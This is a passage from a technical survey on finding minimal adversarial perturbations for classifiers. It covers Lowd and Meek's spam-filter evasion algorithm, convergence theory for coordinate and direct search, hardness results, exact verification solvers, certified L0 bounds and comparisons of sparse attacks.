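With yes-or-no features, the attacker can't measure the weights by making small changes. A reset search can then end arbitrarily far from the minimum, even against a linear classifier.

Suppose one change contributes k to the score, k other changes contribute 1 each, and the input is adversarial when the total is at least k. The search starts with all the changes, so the total is 2k. If it resets the large change first, the total falls to k, and no other reset can succeed. The search then ends with k changes, which is k times the minimum, because the large change alone would have been enough.

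Random order usually avoids this trap. If the search resets any of the small changes first, the large one becomes essential, and the search then resets the remaining small ones. The bad result therefore occurs only if the large change comes first, which has probability 1/(k + 1).

But random order does badly when there are many more small changes than necessary. Suppose the large change contributes 20, 1,000 others contribute 1 each, and the threshold is 20. The search resets the large change if at least 20 small ones are left when it gets there. This is the case for 981 of the large change's 1,001 possible positions in the order, so about 98% of the time the search ends with 20 changes instead of one. Sorting by how much each feature changed doesn't help, because yes-or-no features all change by the same amount.

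### Replacing two changes by one

Lowd and Meek fix this problem with one additional kind of move. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Try to reset each change, and keep every reset that leaves the input adversarial.
2. Try to reset two changes while making one new change, for every combination of two changed features and one unchanged feature. Keep every replacement that leaves the input adversarial.

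Each successful step lowers the number of changes by one, and the algorithm stops when neither step succeeds. For linear classifiers with binary features, where every change counts equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes. That minimum is over all possible sets of changes, not just subsets of the starting changes, because the new change can be to any feature, including one that the starting example left alone.

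In the example with k small changes, the algorithm replaces two of them with the large one. The total is then 2k − 2, which is enough for the algorithm to reset all the other small changes.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that the result has more than twice as many changes as the best solution:

1. Set aside the changes that both have in common. The best solution has m others, and the result has more than 2m others.
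2. Let u be the amount that these other changes have to contribute. In the best solution, m changes contribute at least u, so one of them contributes at least u/m.
3. In the result, no single reset succeeds, so leaving out any one of the other changes brings their total below u.
4. Form m pairs from these changes. At least one change is left over, so the pairs contribute less than u altogether, and the weakest pair contributes less than u/m.
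5. Replacing the weakest pair by the strongest change in the best solution would therefore have kept the input adversarial. The algorithm tries every such replacement, so it would not have stopped.

The replacement still works with exactly 2m other changes, because the weakest pair contributes at most the average. This improves the bound to 2M − 1 changes, where M is the minimum. When one change is enough, the algorithm therefore always finds a one-change solution. In a poster on the same work, Lowd and Meek also describe the result as less than twice the optimum.

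This bound can't be improved. Suppose the threshold is 6 and the search has reached three changes worth 2 each, while two unused changes are worth 3 each. Resetting any change leaves a total of 4, and replacing any two changes with an unused one leaves 5. Both totals are below the threshold, so the algorithm stops at three changes, even though the two unused ones would be enough.

The algorithm never recovers all the weights. Lowd and Meek prove that, with yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given feature can affect the label is NP-complete. In their construction, that feature has a weight between 0 and 1, and the others have whole-number weights. The feature can affect the label only if some of the other weights add up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a subset is a well-known hard problem.

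### The test on spam filters

Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one with naive Bayes and one with maximum entropy. The filters had almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add or remove words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most frequent words, or 1,000 random words. They did 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and list. Because they knew the filters' weights, they could compute the true minimum for comparison.

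| Word list and filter | Median changes | Median ratio to minimum | Worst ratio | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 1.5 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 1.5 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Frequent, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 1.5 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Frequent, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
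| Random, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 1.5 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 1.5 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The typical result was 11% to 17% above the minimum, and none was more than 50% above it. When the minimum is two changes, 50% above is the worst possible result, but the bound allows higher percentages for larger minimums.

The figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a feature with a nonzero weight. These were 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of the runs against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually overcome this by starting from a different pair of emails.

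The replacements account for most of the queries. With 20 changed words and a list of 23,000, there are 190 pairs and 22,980 possible new words, so testing every combination would take about 4.4 million queries. Lowd and Meek reduced this to about 230,000 by dividing the changed words into ten fixed pairs and testing only those. The proof still holds because it requires only one pair that contributes no more than the average, and at least one of the ten must. Even so, few spammers could send that many test messages without the provider noticing.

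### The convex case

Coordinate descent has stronger guarantees when it minimises a smooth convex function. At a point where changing any single coordinate cannot lower the function, all its partial derivatives are zero, and because the function is convex, that point is a global minimum. CoordinateGreedy, the method of Li and colleagues, therefore finds the global minimum of its objective (the classifier's score plus a penalty for the change) if the score is convex and differentiable. Otherwise, they guarantee only a local minimum.

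*Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015), a survey, also gives the speed. Let L be the largest rate at which the slope along any coordinate can change as that coordinate moves, and let σ be a lower bound on the curvature of the function in every direction. If the method picks one of n coordinates at random and moves it by 1/L times its slope, the expected excess over the minimum shrinks by a factor of at least

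> 1 − σ/(nL)

per step. With 784 pixels and σ/L = 0.1, the excess halves in about 5,400 steps, or seven passes.

These results apply to few real attacks because a deep network's score, unlike a linear filter's, is generally not convex. The minimum of the combined objective also isn't necessarily the smallest adversarial perturbation, as the earlier examples with different cost weights showed.

### Why the hard constraint is different

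A search that has to stay adversarial can get stuck even when the adversarial region and the L2 distance are both convex. On the slanted boundary, where z₁ + z₂ must be at least 1, this can happen at points like (0.9, 0.1).

The best-known theorem for functions with kinks or jumps comes from Tseng, in *Convergence of a Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nondifferentiable Minimization*. It covers functions of the form

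> f₀(z₁, …, zₙ) + f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ),

where f₀ is smooth and each of the other terms depends on only one coordinate or block. These other terms don't have to be smooth. Under further conditions on continuity and shape, every point that the search keeps returning close to is stationary, which means that no direction lowers the function at first.

A constraint fits this form if we can write it as a sum of terms, one per pixel, that are 0 for permitted values and infinite for others. The pixel range fits because whether one pixel is between 0 and 1 doesn't depend on the others. The adversarial constraint usually doesn't fit. With the slanted boundary, for example, z₁ = 0.2 is permitted if z₂ is 0.9 but not if z₂ is 0.5. If an image were adversarial exactly when one pixel was at least 0.3 and another was at least 0.6, the constraint would fit, and bisecting each pixel would find the minimum.

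Tseng uses a condition called regularity to extend conclusions about single coordinates to all directions. A function is regular at a point if, when no move along a single coordinate decreases it, no move in any other direction does either. This condition fails at (0.9, 0.1) on the slanted boundary. No permitted change to a single coordinate reduces the L2 distance there, but lowering one coordinate while raising the other does.

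Shi and colleagues note that a single term that is neither smooth nor separable can make coordinate descent fail. One of their examples is Warga's convex function |x − y| − min(x, y). Its value at (0, 0) is 0, and changing either variable alone increases it, so coordinate descent gets stuck there even though the value at (1, 1) is −1.

### Replacing the constraint with a smooth penalty

A smooth penalty restores the guarantee, at a price. On the slanted boundary, we could minimise

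> ½(z₁² + z₂²) + (c/2)·max(0, 1 − z₁ − z₂)².

This function is smooth and convex, so coordinate descent reaches its minimum, where both coordinates equal c/(1 + 2c). With c = 10, each coordinate is 0.476 and their sum is 0.95, so the result isn't adversarial. Aiming for a sum of 1.1 instead of 1 fixes this and gives an adversarial example with an L2 size of 0.74, compared with the smallest possible size of 0.71.

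A larger c brings the result closer to the boundary but slows the search. Starting from (1, 0) with the original target of 1, the search takes about 40 exact updates to bring both coordinates within 0.01 of their final values if c = 10, and about 390 if c = 100. As c grows, the penalty behaves more like the hard constraint, and the search hardly moves away from (1, 0). The penalty method also needs the classifier's score, because hard labels don't show how far the sum is from 1.

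Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace L0, the count of changed values, with a smooth measure. In its simplest form, this measure is the sum of 1 − exp(−δᵢ²/(2σ²)), where σ sets the amount of smoothing. The sum approaches the count as σ goes to zero. They state that their gradient-based attack converges to a stationary point.

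A stationary point of such a measure can include changes that the attack doesn't need. With σ = 0.05, changes of 0.45 and 0.5 each add almost exactly 1 to the sum. The slope there is practically zero, so following it doesn't move an unneeded change back toward zero.

### Powell's cycling example

Smoothness without convexity isn't enough either. In 1973, Powell published a smooth function of three variables on which coordinate descent goes round in circles:

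> f = −(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) + the sum of max(0, |xᵢ| − 1)² over the three variables.

The best value for each variable depends on the sum s of the other two. It is 1 + s/2 if s is positive and −1 + s/2 if s is negative. Here are the first six updates from (−1.8, 1.4, −1.2), taking the variables in the order 1, 2, 3.

| Update | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.8 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| x₁ | 1.1 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
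| x₂ | 1.1 | −1.05 | −1.2 |
| x₃ | 1.1 | −1.05 | 1.025 |
| x₁ | −1.0125 | −1.05 | 1.025 |
| x₂ | −1.0125 | 1.00625 | 1.025 |
| x₃ | −1.0125 | 1.00625 | −1.003125 |

After six updates, the signs are the same as at the start. The cycle then repeats, and the points get closer to six corners of the cube each time. The function's value approaches 1, although it is −3 at (1, 1, 1). *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* describes that corner as a minimum, but the function keeps falling beyond it and is −9 at (2, 2, 2).

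The cycle depends on the fact that, at each of the six corners, the two neighbours of the next variable to change happen to add up to zero, so every value between −1 and 1 is equally good for that variable. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* cites a theorem by Bertsekas that guarantees convergence if the minimum along each coordinate is always unique. The survey also notes that small disturbances break the cycle, and that updating the variables in random order should lead away from it within a few steps.

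*On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* (2020) uses a descent condition that forces the steps to shrink toward zero, which prevents endless cycling. The search may still cycle for a long time before it stops doing so.

Even for smooth convex functions, the points may never settle. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) constructs a function of two variables on which alternating minimisation keeps travelling around a square. A search that only moves coordinates toward x can't cycle, because no coordinate moves back. The examples matter for penalised searches and for attacks that move coordinates in both directions.

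### What shrinking steps guarantee

Direct search methods compare function values without using gradients. *Optimization by Direct Search* (Kolda, Lewis and Torczon, 2003) describes the simplest one, compass search, which tries a step of length Δ up and down along each coordinate, accepts any improvement, and halves Δ when every step fails.

For a smooth function, a failed round gives useful information about the gradient. Let M be the largest rate at which the gradient can change from one point to another. After a round in which all 2n steps fail,

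> length of the gradient ≤ √n · M · Δ.

Along at least one of the 2n directions, the function initially falls at a rate of at least the gradient's length divided by √n. If a step of length Δ in that direction fails, the slope must have changed by at least that much along the way. The slope can change by at most MΔ over that distance, so the gradient's length is at most √n MΔ.

So as Δ goes to zero, the gradient at the failed rounds goes to zero too. With 784 coordinates and M = 1, if a round with steps of 0.01 fails, the gradient's norm is at most 0.28. Lowering this bound to 0.01 requires steps of about 0.00036.

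A small step size proves much less when the search must stay adversarial. At (1, 0) on the slanted boundary, the gradient of the distance still has length 1, but every step toward x, however short, fails because it leads to a point that isn't adversarial.

Kinks in the function can cause the same problem even without a constraint. Kolda and colleagues give the example of a function whose value at any point is half the larger of the point's squared distances to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The function is strictly convex and has its minimum, 1, at (0, 0). At (1, 1) its value is 2, and every step along a single coordinate from there increases it. In their tests, compass search often ended at a point like this.

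### Rejecting every non-adversarial point

Optimisation researchers call the strict rule an extreme barrier, which treats the objective as infinite wherever a point violates the constraints. *Nonlinear Derivative-free Constrained Optimization with a Penalty-Interior Point Method and Direct Search* (2024) notes that this saves evaluations, because the search computes the objective only at feasible points. An adversarial search saves no queries this way, because it needs a query to check the constraint but not to compute the distance.

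Kolda and colleagues show how an extreme barrier can stall a search with fixed directions. Near a flat boundary, some directions lead out of the permitted region and the others raise the objective. To avoid this, Kolda and colleagues add directions parallel to the boundary. On the slanted boundary, these directions lower one coordinate and raise the other, like the exchanges described earlier.

A search can work out the right directions in advance if it knows the linear constraints, but a hard-label attacker doesn't know which way the boundary faces. *Mesh Adaptive Direct Search Algorithms for Constrained Optimization* (Audet and Dennis, 2004) offers a more general solution. Its method, MADS, keeps generating new directions instead of reusing the same axes, so that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible direction. In one version, if the relevant points converge to a single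 limit, this happens with probability 1 around that limit.

For an objective like the L2 distance, which is smooth away from x, this rules out points like (0.9, 0.1) as limits. At the limit, no direction that leads into the adversarial region initially reduces the distance. The guarantee is only local, since a closer adversarial region may exist elsewhere. It also requires the adversarial region to have some room around the limit point. For example, if an image is adversarial only when two pixels are exactly equal, almost every new direction immediately leaves the region.

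At (1, 0) on the slanted boundary, one in eight random directions keeps the input adversarial and reduces the distance if the step is short enough. With 784 coordinates that can move both ways, about 24% of random directions do so at the corresponding stuck point. However, a typical successful direction reduces the distance only for steps shorter than about 0.05, so the search needs many steps. The share of useful directions also falls toward zero as the search approaches the minimum.

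### The guarantee for greedy word substitution

Attacks that add changes one at a time can have a different kind of guarantee. Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the highest target-class score that an attacker can reach by replacing only words in the set S. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a word to a small set raises the score at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

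If f is submodular, a greedy attack that always adds the most helpful word achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase for the same number of words. Suppose the best m words would raise the score by G. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/m of the remaining gap to G at every step. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ times G, which is less than G/e.

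This guarantee applies to the score, not the number of words. For example, if the ten best words raise the score from 0.02 to 0.8, ten greedy choices are guaranteed to reach only about 0.53, which is below the threshold of 0.7 that Lei and colleagues use. The same argument guarantees that 20 greedy choices will reach 0.7.

Lei and colleagues present two theorems with conditions under which neural networks are submodular in this sense. Their experiments use networks that don't meet these conditions:

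| | Conditions in the theorem | Network in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Word windows don't overlap, output weights aren't negative, no replacement lowers any filter's response, no dropout or softmax | Windows of three words, ordinary training |
| Recurrent | One hidden unit, positive weights, activation that rises ever more slowly | LSTM with 512 hidden units |

Windows in convolutional text networks usually overlap, and ordinary training produces both positive and negative weights. The condition on the activation also excludes the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, because its slope rises from 0 to 1.

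There is also a counterexample to the convolutional theorem that meets all its stated conditions. It uses one filter with a window of two words, followed by a ReLU. The filter's total is −1.5 for the original text, and replacing either word adds 1. Replacing one word leaves the total negative, so the output stays at 0, while replacing both gives 0.5. The second replacement raises the output more than the first. The theorem holds if each window covers a single word and each word has a single possible replacement.

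The 63% guarantee applies only to an attack that picks the word with the largest actual gain, whereas the main method of Lei and colleagues picks words by their gradients. Together with sentence paraphrasing, that method reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.6% to 23.1%. But this result doesn't show that the network is submodular or that the attack comes within any particular factor of the best one.

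Submodularity doesn't guarantee that resets find the minimum either. The example with one large change and k small ones is purely additive, the simplest submodular case, yet resets with hard labels can end with k changes. An attack that has access to the scores and adds the most helpful change first finds the minimum immediately.

### GreedyPixel and the global optimum

Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim for GreedyPixel, which changes one pixel at a time and accepts only changes that lower the loss. They write that it "asymptotically approaches the global optimum" if it keeps making passes over the image.

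The loss converges because it never rises. The search must eventually run out of improvements, since each colour channel has a limited number of possible values. But once a full pass brings no improvement, later passes will test the same changes and reject them again, so they can't bring the result any closer to the global optimum.

An example with two greyscale pixels shows that GreedyPixel can miss the best combination. Suppose that each pixel can be brighter or darker than the original by a fixed amount. The loss is 0 if both are brighter, −1 if both are darker, and 1 if they differ. Once both are brighter, changing either one alone raises the loss to 1, so GreedyPixel never makes both darker.

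Wang and colleagues also say that the result is often close to the global optimum in practice. Their evidence is that GreedyPixel reaches a lower loss than two other attacks, but none of the three results is known to be optimal. GreedyPixel considers only the largest permitted changes. To justify this, they report that 70.43% of the changes made by AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, were of this size. The rest were smaller, so the global optimum may lie outside the combinations that GreedyPixel can reach.

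### How hard the exact problem is

No efficient method is likely to find the minimum for every neural network, even with full access to the weights. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. No algorithm can always solve such a problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

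Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that even approximating the minimum is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest L1 perturbation for a ReLU network with n neurons. This factor is about 6.8 for 1,000 neurons, but the theorem covers networks of unbounded size, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for any particular size.

A small network shows why L0 is difficult. It is built from a list of items and a collection of sets that each contain some of those items. The network has one input coordinate for each set, which can range from 0 to 1 and is 0 in the original input. For each item, one hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the coordinates for the sets that contain the item. An input is adversarial when the outputs of the hidden units add up to at most 0.5.

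An item that isn't in any of the chosen sets adds 1 to the total, so the changed coordinates have to cover every item. If they do, setting them all to 1 brings the total to zero. The smallest L0 perturbation therefore corresponds to the smallest collection of sets that covers all the items. Finding that collection is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard and hard to approximate within a factor much smaller than the logarithm of the number of items.

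The L0 minimum is hard to find in this example even though the test is monotone and the adversarial region is convex. The L1 and L2 minimums of the same network are easy to compute, because minimising a convex distance over a convex region is a standard problem. Weng and colleagues need a more complicated network for their L1 result.

For attacks on text, Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best m replacements is NP-hard in general, even for some convex classifiers.

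These are all worst-case results. They show that no polynomial-time method can succeed on every network unless P = NP, but they don't show that the minimum is hard to find for a particular trained network and input.

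## Measuring how far the result lies from the true minimum

Few real classifiers meet the conditions for a proof, so users have to measure how close a search came to the minimum. They can compare its result with the exact minimum from a solver, a certified lower bound, or the result of a stronger attack.

| Comparison | Example finding | What follows for the 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | The minimum is 9 | The result is a third larger than necessary |
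| Certified lower bound | No adversarial example changes fewer than 5 pixels | The result is at most 2.4 times the minimum |
| Stronger attack | An adversarial example with 10 changed pixels | The result is at least 1.2 times the minimum |

A lower bound and a stronger attack together would place the result between 1.2 and 2.4 times the minimum. If the stronger attack finds no smaller example, the 12 pixels may still be far from the minimum, because both attacks may have missed the same smaller example.

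### Exact minimums for tree ensembles

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed both an exact method and a greedy one for ensembles of decision trees. The exact method turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Create a yes-or-no variable for each question the trees ask, such as whether pixel 5 is below 0.3.
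2. Rule out contradictory answers. A pixel below 0.3, for instance, is also below 0.7.
3. Pick one leaf in each tree that agrees with the answers.
4. Require the scores of these leaves to add up to the wrong class.
5. Minimise the distance from x. The answers determine this distance, because the cheapest way to satisfy them is to move each pixel just past the nearest threshold that it has to cross.

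The greedy method is a coordinate descent for L0 that starts at the original input. At each step, it finds the single feature change that moves the score furthest toward the other class, and it stops when the label changes.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked 100 images that every classifier labeled correctly. The solver found exact minimums for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and for a random forest of 80 trees. They then used the greedy method to generate more than 11 million altered training images, each with up to 28 changed pixels, and trained a hardened ensemble on them. On this ensemble, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core processor, so they gave it the greedy solution as a starting point and took the best solution it had found after an hour.

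They do not report how far the greedy solutions were from the exact ones, although they could have run both methods on the same images. Their ranking of classifiers also mixes exact minimums with upper bounds. The trees were less robust than the linear classifiers, and this comparison is sound because the exact solver handled both. For a neural network and a support vector machine, however, they had only gradient descent and coordinate descent. Evading the hardened trees took more changed pixels than evading the support vector machine, but both figures are upper bounds, so the true order could be different.

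### Exact minimums for a small neural network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the gap directly for a gradient-based attack, using Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear when the set of units that output zero is fixed, so the solver searches through the possible sets and rules out many at once.

Reluplex determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of x. To find the minimum distance, Carlini and colleagues started from the result of Carlini and Wagner's attack and repeatedly halved the range in which the minimum could lie, until the range was narrower than 0.001. The same procedure could start from the result of a coordinate search.

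Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and was 97% accurate. They took ten images and tried to turn each one into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases for each norm. They repeated the test on a copy of the network trained on adversarial examples. The table covers only the cases the solver finished.

| Network and norm | Cases solved | Attack's average distance | Average minimum | Average improvement per case |
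|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack's result was usually close to the true minimum, but in many cases the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, which the averages don't show. When the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for the others too, because gradient descent had initially moved away from the closest example. Taking random steps before the descent didn't help much. Taking a small step toward the true minimum did help, but that requires already knowing where the minimum is.

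The solved cases were also the easier ones. On the standard network with L-infinity, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, so it was about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. The gap on the timed-out cases could be larger or smaller than 11.6%. With L1, the solver needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to compute absolute values, and it finished only six cases on the standard network.

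The second row shows why the gap should be computed for each image. The average distance fell by 11%, from 1.94 to 1.73, while the average improvement per image was 35%. The percentages differ because images with small distances have little effect on the average distance but count as much as any other image in the average improvement.

These results don't apply directly to L0 or to greedy coordinate search, which Carlini and colleagues didn't test. For coordinate methods, the best exact comparisons are still those on simpler classifiers, such as Lowd and Meek's on linear spam filters and Pigmans's on trees.

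### What exact verification could handle in 2025 and 2026

Solvers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests them on shared networks and hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. It bounds the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

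The 2026 problems included image classifiers of very different sizes:

- Two residual networks for CIFAR-100 had 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem.
- Two vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters each, because their designers kept them small enough to verify.
- VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, had 138 million parameters. Its problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image.

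The tools can't necessarily solve every problem on a network just because it was in the competition. Tests on six networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet give better evidence of what the tools can solve. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN tried 10,000 problems on each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It failed to finish 5.0% of them overall, and between 1.3% and 14.3% on individual networks. All six were trained with methods that make robustness easier to prove, so ordinarily trained networks of the same size are likely to be harder.

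Each of these problems covers only one perturbation size. Finding the minimum by binary search could require solving ten of them per image, which would take nearly three hours if each took the full 1,000 seconds. That is feasible for a sample of images but not for a whole test set.

L0 adds a further difficulty because finding the minimum requires an answer for every possible choice of pixels, whereas the single-pixel problems for VGG-16 specify which pixel may change. A 784-pixel image has about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of eight pixels, too many to check separately even if a solver can check each one quickly.

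Even an exact answer depends on rounding, because tools are often designed for ideal arithmetic, which has no rounding errors. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore created a separate category for adversarial examples that meet the output conditions only to within 0.0001. Such an example earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof that none exists. A coordinate search that ends very close to the boundary can produce such examples.

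### A certified lower bound for L0

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) builds a classifier whose L0 robustness is easy to bound without checking sets of pixels one by one. For each image, the classifier keeps k random pixels, hides the rest and uses an ordinary network to label what remains. It repeats this 10,000 times and returns the most common label.

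An attacker who changes ρ pixels can affect only the votes in which at least one of those pixels is visible. In an image with d pixels, the share of such votes is

> Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the correct label has more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, it keeps its majority whatever values the attacker gives those ρ pixels.

For MNIST, Levine and Feizi used k = 45. The correct label then needs 87.8% of the votes when ρ = 8 (Δ ≈ 0.378) and 98.0% when ρ = 11. When ρ = 12, Δ exceeds 0.5 and even a unanimous vote is not enough, so the method can't certify more than 11 pixels at k = 45, however robust the classifier is. Showing the classifier fewer pixels raises this limit but makes the votes less reliable. At k = 20, the median certificate was only 3 pixels.

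At k = 45, the median certified radius was 8 pixels, with 95% confidence for each image. Levine and Feizi then attacked the same classifier with Pointwise, taking the best of ten restarts on each of 275 images, and the median perturbation was 31 pixels. The median minimum is therefore probably more than 8 pixels and at most 31, so the greedy result could be anywhere from optimal to more than three times the minimum.

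The two ends of this range measure slightly different events. Levine and Feizi counted an attack as successful if the classifier abstained because the vote was too close, and their published examples lie on the boundary between classes, so a clear misclassification might take more than 31 pixels. The certificate guarantees that the correct label would win if the classifier could count every possible vote, but not that 10,000 votes are enough to avoid an abstention. The certified median also covers the whole test set rather than the 275 attacked images.

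The certificate applies only to the voting classifier. Schott and colleagues found a Pointwise median of 9 pixels on an ordinary network, close to 8, but the certificate doesn't limit how far below 9 that network's true minimum could be.

On colour images, the median certificate was 7 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 16 for ImageNet. At the settings that gave these certificates, the method lowered accuracy from 93% for the ordinary version of the network to at most 78% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 61% on ImageNet.

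For an ordinary classifier, brute force can provide a very small lower bound on the number of changed pixels. An 8-bit MNIST image has 784 × 255 = 199,920 variants that differ in one pixel. If a deterministic classifier labels all of them correctly, at least two pixels have to change, so a search that ended with two changed pixels has found the minimum. Ruling out two-pixel changes this way would take about 20 billion queries.

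### Comparison with stronger attacks

Most evaluations compare the result with those of other attacks, because attacks scale to any network. Zhou and colleagues compared three hard-label attacks with two that use gradients, σ-zero and PGD₀. σ-zero minimises a smooth substitute for L0, while PGD₀ follows the gradient and keeps only the most useful changes. The table gives the median share of channel values that each attack changed on CIFAR-10, with the approximate number out of 3,072 in brackets. The hard-label attacks had 500 queries in the untargeted test and 2,000 in the targeted one.

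| Attack | Uses gradients | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | No | 0.59% (18) | 22.36% (687) |
| SparseEvo | No | 2.15% (66) | 1.81% (56) |
| RLGPA | No | 0.26% (8) | 0.85% (26) |
| PGD₀ | Yes | 0.68% (21) | 1.56% (48) |
| σ-zero | Yes | 0.13% (4) | 0.36% (11) |

In the untargeted test, σ-zero found adversarial examples with about 4 changed values, so the Pointwise median was at least 4.5 times the median minimum. RLGPA also chooses only among resets, yet its result was less than half the Pointwise result. Part of the excess therefore came from the order of the resets or the starting example, not from the restriction to resets.

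Pointwise mostly failed in the targeted test, where only 11% of its results had at most 5% of the values changed, compared with 99% for RLGPA. Pointwise's median was more than 60 times that of σ-zero, mostly because of the limit of 2,000 queries. The σ-zero figure is less certain here because Zhou and colleagues had to adapt the attack to targeted use.

PGD₀ uses gradients but changed more values than Pointwise in the untargeted test (21 versus 18), so gradient access alone did not guarantee a better result. Counting pixels instead of values might reverse the order. PGD₀ limits the number of pixels and can change all three channels of each, so its 21 values may be only 7 pixels, while the 18 values changed by Pointwise could be spread over 6 to 18 pixels.

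Even σ-zero's result isn't the minimum. On a set of CIFAR-10 networks with fixed pixel budgets, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack, the combination of three attacks described earlier. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores gradient-based attacks against the smallest perturbations that any of the tested attacks found. A high score therefore means that an attack came close to the best known result, which may also be above the minimum.

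Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, give a more favourable picture of Pointwise. They introduced CornerSearch, an attack that uses the classifier's scores. It tries every pixel at its extreme values and ranks these changes by how much each helps. It then tests random combinations of the 100 best, starting with two pixels and increasing to 50. With ten classes, this can take 10,000 queries for each number of pixels.

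They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with ten restarts for Pointwise. The table shows the median number of pixels changed, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | Uses gradients | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | No | 8 (92.4%) | 3 (100%) |
| CornerSearch | No | 7 (97.4%) | 2 (99.6%) |
| SparseFool | Yes | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | Yes | 44 (87.9%) | 11 (100%) |
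| JSMA | Yes | 46 (99.6%) | 47 (100%) |

Pointwise came within one pixel of CornerSearch and beat all three gradient attacks. Some of its advantage may come from weak settings for the other attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 46 pixels on MNIST here, compared with 16 in its original paper, where it had to reach random target classes, which is harder. The network and the implementation were different, and either could explain the gap.

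### Gradient masking

The difference can be much larger on networks trained to resist attacks. Croce and Hein trained MNIST networks in several ways and measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly when an attack may change up to 15 pixels. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Training | Pointwise | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
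| Against L-infinity attacks | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| Against L0 attacks | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

Pointwise, which uses only the network's predicted labels, found 15-pixel changes that fooled the second network on almost every image. Someone who ran only SparseFool would have concluded that the network resists nearly all changes of that size. Schott and colleagues had obtained a similar result on a network trained in the same way, where the Pointwise median was 4 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network.

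The likely cause is gradient masking, where the gradient gives little or misleading information about which changes would cause an error. For example, some of the networks described earlier first turn every pixel black or white. For a pixel at 0.1, the gradient is zero because a tiny change has no effect, but moving the pixel to 0.9 may change the label. Training against small changes to every pixel can push a network toward this behaviour because it rewards ignoring small changes. SparseFool's use of L1 as a substitute for L0 may also contribute to the gap.

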